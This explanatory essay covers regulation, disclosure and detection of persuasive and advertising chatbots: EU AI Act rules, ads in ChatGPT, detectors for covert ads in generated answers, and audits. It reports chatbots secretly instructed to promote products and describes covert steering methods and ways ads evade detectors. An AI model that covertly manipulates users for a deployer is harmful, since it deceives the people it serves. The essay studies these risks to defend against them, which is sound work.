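Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Nearly everyone in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognized the AI without a notice, so a campaign using such a chatbot might argue that it didn't need one. The rule matters most for chatbots that could pass for a person, like "Emma" on the car dealer's website. It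 doesn't require Emma to disclose who wants to influence the visitor or what they want the visitor to do.

A stricter rule, in Article 5 of the same law, has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Article 5 also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation, subject to the same condition about harm.

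The chatbots in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues meet some of these conditions. They had instructions to hide that they were promoting certain books, and they changed about a third of readers' choices. But those readers ended up with a different well-liked novel, which is hard to call a significant harm. The law's preamble also says that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A chatbot that used the same techniques to sell a ruinous loan would be a better candidate for a ban.

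Like the rule on host selling, Article 5 restricts what companies do and doesn't depend on users noticing anything, but someone still has to discover the violation. Anyone watching television can see Fred Flintstone selling cereal during his own show, whereas a chatbot's user sees only one conversation.

The EU's rules for political advertising require more disclosure. Under Regulation 2024/900, political advertisements must be labelled as such and name their sponsors. An advertiser that uses personal data to choose who sees an advertisement must also explain the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not cover chatbots, but they consider it a better model for chatbot rules than the AI Act's labels.

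The current rules can require different disclosures for the same message. Suppose a campaign for a flat tax buys a banner on a news site. The banner has to name the campaign. If the campaign instead makes its arguments through a chatbot that debates the tax with visitors for ten minutes, Article 50 requires only a notice that the visitor is talking to an AI, although the conversation is likely to be far more persuasive than the banner.

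### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* reports that they went first to logged-in American adults on the free version or the cheap Go plan, while the more expensive plans stayed ad-free. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that OpenAI will always label them and keep them visually separate from the answer.

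Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) reported on June 29 that OpenAI had since replaced the word "Sponsored" with "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the box to the right side of each advertisement. The new word may be clearer, since labels containing "advertising" did better than others in the meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues. But people who read from left to right may be slower to notice a label on the right, so the combined effect is hard to predict.

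Other companies made different choices. In February 2026, Search Engine Journal reported that Anthropic was using its refusal to run advertisements as a selling point. Google was showing them in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, but not in its assistant, Gemini. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said Google had no current plans for advertisements in Gemini. He distinguished search from assistants, where trust is personal.

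Outsiders can easily check the label, as the writer at Search Engine Roundtable did by looking for it in ChatGPT. They can't tell just by looking whether advertising influences the answers. If ChatGPT recommends a brand of luggage and an ad for that brand appears underneath, the brand may have paid only for the ad, and both may be there because the user asked about luggage.

Researchers could test this by sending ChatGPT thousands of identical shopping questions, before and after a brand starts to advertise, from accounts that show advertising and from paid accounts that don't. They could then compare how often the answers mention that brand and how they describe its competitors. Comparing accounts alone would miss a bias that also affected paid accounts, so the comparison over time is necessary. A change in the model could look like favoritism, so the researchers would also need to follow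 similar brands that never advertised.

### How each safeguard would work for a chatbot

Most of the safeguards for children have a fairly close equivalent for chatbots, but the evidence for those equivalents is uneven.

| Safeguard for children | What it depends on | Equivalent for chatbots | Evidence for the equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons about advertising | The person's knowledge | Training adults to resist AI persuasion | A short warning just before a chat helped; this doesn't show that training lasts |
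| Bumpers, labels and icons | The person's attention | Sponsorship labels and intent disclosure | Labels did little in a shop; intent disclosure halved a chatbot's effect on opinions |
| Bumpers, labels and icons | The person's attention, and software that finds the advertising | Software that flags advertisements | Good results on artificial advertisements |
| Ban on host selling | The seller's conduct | Advertisements kept outside the answer | Indirect support from the bookshop experiment |
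| Stations' records and license checks | The seller's conduct and an inspector | Audits of deployers' instructions | The disclosure experiments assumed honest instructions |
| Quebec's ban | The seller's conduct | A ban on hidden or manipulative promotion | The EU has a partial ban; its effect on users is a separate question from its wording |

Keeping advertisements outside a chatbot's answer resembles the ban on host selling. Children who have just watched Fred Flintstone like him, and the ban stops an advertiser from using him to sell to them in the next commercial break. A person who has just received good advice from a chatbot may similarly trust its next recommendation. If the advertisement has to appear in a separate box, the advertiser can't present it as the chatbot's advice.

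In the bookshop experiment, using the catalog's neutral descriptions for every book removed about 83 percent of the chatbot's influence, while the forewarning and labels removed 14 percent, both measured against random choice. The experiment did not test a separate box, and a rule would work this well only if shops followed it.

### Software that flags advertisements

Ordinary ad blockers identify advertisements by the web addresses they come from or the code that loads them. Neither method works when the advertisement is a sentence in a chatbot's answer, so the blocker has to analyze the text itself.

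Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, collected answers from two AI search engines, had GPT-4 insert advertisements into some of them, and then tried to detect the advertisements automatically. When simply asked to find them, GPT-4 found 77 percent, but more than half of its alarms were false. Much smaller language models did far better after training on examples, and the best one found 97 percent with few false alarms.

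Three people then judged some of the answers that GPT-4 had got wrong. They missed only three of the 50 advertisements that GPT-4 had missed. Their task was to look for advertising, which may explain why they did much better than the participants in the study by Tang and colleagues, many of whom saw a brand without suspecting an advertisement. But they also agreed with GPT-4 on 26 of 50 answers that it had wrongly flagged as advertising. The search engines had generated these answers without any inserted advertisement, sometimes repeating the enthusiastic language of a company's website. Software that looks for promotional language will therefore flag some answers that nobody paid for.

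A trained detector may also learn the habits of one advertiser. GPT-4 often introduced its advertisements with phrases such as "for those who", and the trained models learned to recognize them. An advertiser could easily avoid such phrases.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested how well detectors handle changes in advertising style. They trained seven detectors on one large collection of answers, then created new advertisements for the same products. Some were overt, and others were covert, for instance mentioning a product as one option among several. Each kind had an emotional version and a rational one that gave reasons such as a low price. The instructions for the covert rational advertisements ruled out "for those" and several other telltale phrases. Newer language models wrote some of the advertisements.

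The table gives the share of advertisements that four of the detectors each found, first for advertisements in the style they were trained on and then for covert, rational advertisements written by newer models.

| Detector | Familiar style | Covert and rational, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, judging each word | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, judging each word | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| MPNet, judging pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
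| Random forest, counting words | 91.4% | 43.0% |

Covert advertisements were harder to detect than overt ones, and rational ones were generally harder to detect than emotional ones. The best detector was barely affected, scoring at least 98.8 percent on every style. The simplest detectors were affected most, which is a practical problem because an ad blocker should ideally be simple enough to run on an ordinary phone.

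Even with the best detector, a larger share of alarms would be false in everyday use than in this test. About 31 percent of the test answers contained an advertisement, and the detector wrongly flagged roughly 10 of the 4,316 that did not, or about 0.2 percent. If only 1 in 100 answers contained an advertisement, the detector would find nearly all of the 100 advertisements in 10,000 answers but also flag about 22 answers without one. Nearly one alarm in five would be false. That is probably acceptable for a small warning sign but less so for software that deletes text. Deleting also requires finding exactly where the advertisement begins and ends, and the best detector correctly located only about 69 percent of the advertising passages when newer models wrote covert, rational advertisements.

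A more serious limitation is that all of these advertisements were added to finished answers. Each one named a product, and removing it would have restored the original answer. The bookshop's chatbots, by contrast, did much of their steering in what they wrote about the other books. No sentence in such an answer is an advertisement, so this kind of detector may have nothing to find. Some researchers have also proposed letting advertisers bid to influence each word as the model writes, which could slightly bias an entire answer. Heineking and colleagues plan to test their detectors on answers of this kind.

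### Checking the deployer's instructions

The audits that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr call for would check whether an intent disclosure is honest. Television stations already keep records for the FCC that serve a similar purpose.

An auditor could require a shop to keep a dated copy of every set of instructions it sends to its chatbot, then compare these with what the shop tells its customers. The auditor would quickly find an instruction to favor one brand of running shoes, which a customer might never suspect. The threat of an audit, like a duty to disclose, could also deter some shops from favoring a brand.

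A shop could also steer a chatbot in ways that its written instructions wouldn't show. It could use a second model to choose among draft replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with political arguments, and pick the one most likely to sell a certain brand. It could train the chatbot on conversations that favor the brand, or give it a catalog that describes some products better than others. To catch these methods, an auditor would have to question the chatbot many times and look for a pattern in its answers. This takes more work than reading the instructions but doesn't rely on the shop's honesty.

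### Training adults to resist

The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested comes closest to training, but people read it just before the conversation. Training has to help someone who meets a persuasive chatbot weeks later, without a fresh reminder about motives.

Older advertising research suggests that adults can learn to resist persuasion selectively. In 2002 the psychologist Brad Sagarin and colleagues taught students to tell whether an expert in an advertisement had real authority on the subject. Afterward, advertisements with fake authorities persuaded the students less, and advertisements with real ones persuaded them more. The effect carried over to advertisements they hadn't seen and lasted beyond the session. It was strongest when the researchers first showed students that a fake authority had just fooled them. This makes sense if, as Kirmani and Campbell found, people tend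 to think persuasion tactics work mostly on others.

In a similar lesson about chatbots, people could choose a product with a chatbot's help and then learn how the chatbot had steered them. Some of Salvi's readers gave up their books after such an explanation. Teaching people what to look for next time would be harder. A student can learn that an actor in a white coat isn't a doctor, but a chatbot may steer a buyer with a remark that is true, such as that another shoe runs small. The most useful habit to teach might be checking one or two important claims elsewhere before buying.

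### What the safeguards cost

Many safeguards against exploitative chatbots would also make well-intentioned ones less effective, such as one a health service might use to persuade people to get vaccinated or quit smoking. The partisan warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested, for example, made it harder to correct economic misconceptions. In a study by Ballot and colleagues, a chatbot lowered confidence in pandemic conspiracy theories by about 7 points when people knew it was an AI. If disclosing its intent halved that effect, as it did for British policy opinions, about 3.5 points would remain.

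Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognize this tradeoff. In their study, disclosing the chatbot's intent also made people rate it 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, and they ask whether people will come to dislike the causes that use such chatbots. A smoker who closes the window after reading that the chatbot has been told to change their mind will also miss the information about quitting.

These drawbacks are a reason to choose the wording carefully, but a health service would find it hard to defend a chatbot that worked only as long as people didn't know its purpose. In many cases they would know it anyway. Someone who opens a chatbot called "Quit Smoking Coach" already knows its aim from the name, so a notice would probably add little.

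Banning all advertising in chatbots has a different drawback: it could leave people who can't afford a subscription with less access. OpenAI argues that advertisements help pay for free and cheap access to ChatGPT, and it lets free users turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. A ban on only paid promotion inside answers would still allow companies to sell advertisements in separate boxes. It would also leave the health service free to argue for vaccination, since no advertiser is paying for the argument, but it would not cover a political campaign that runs its own chatbot.
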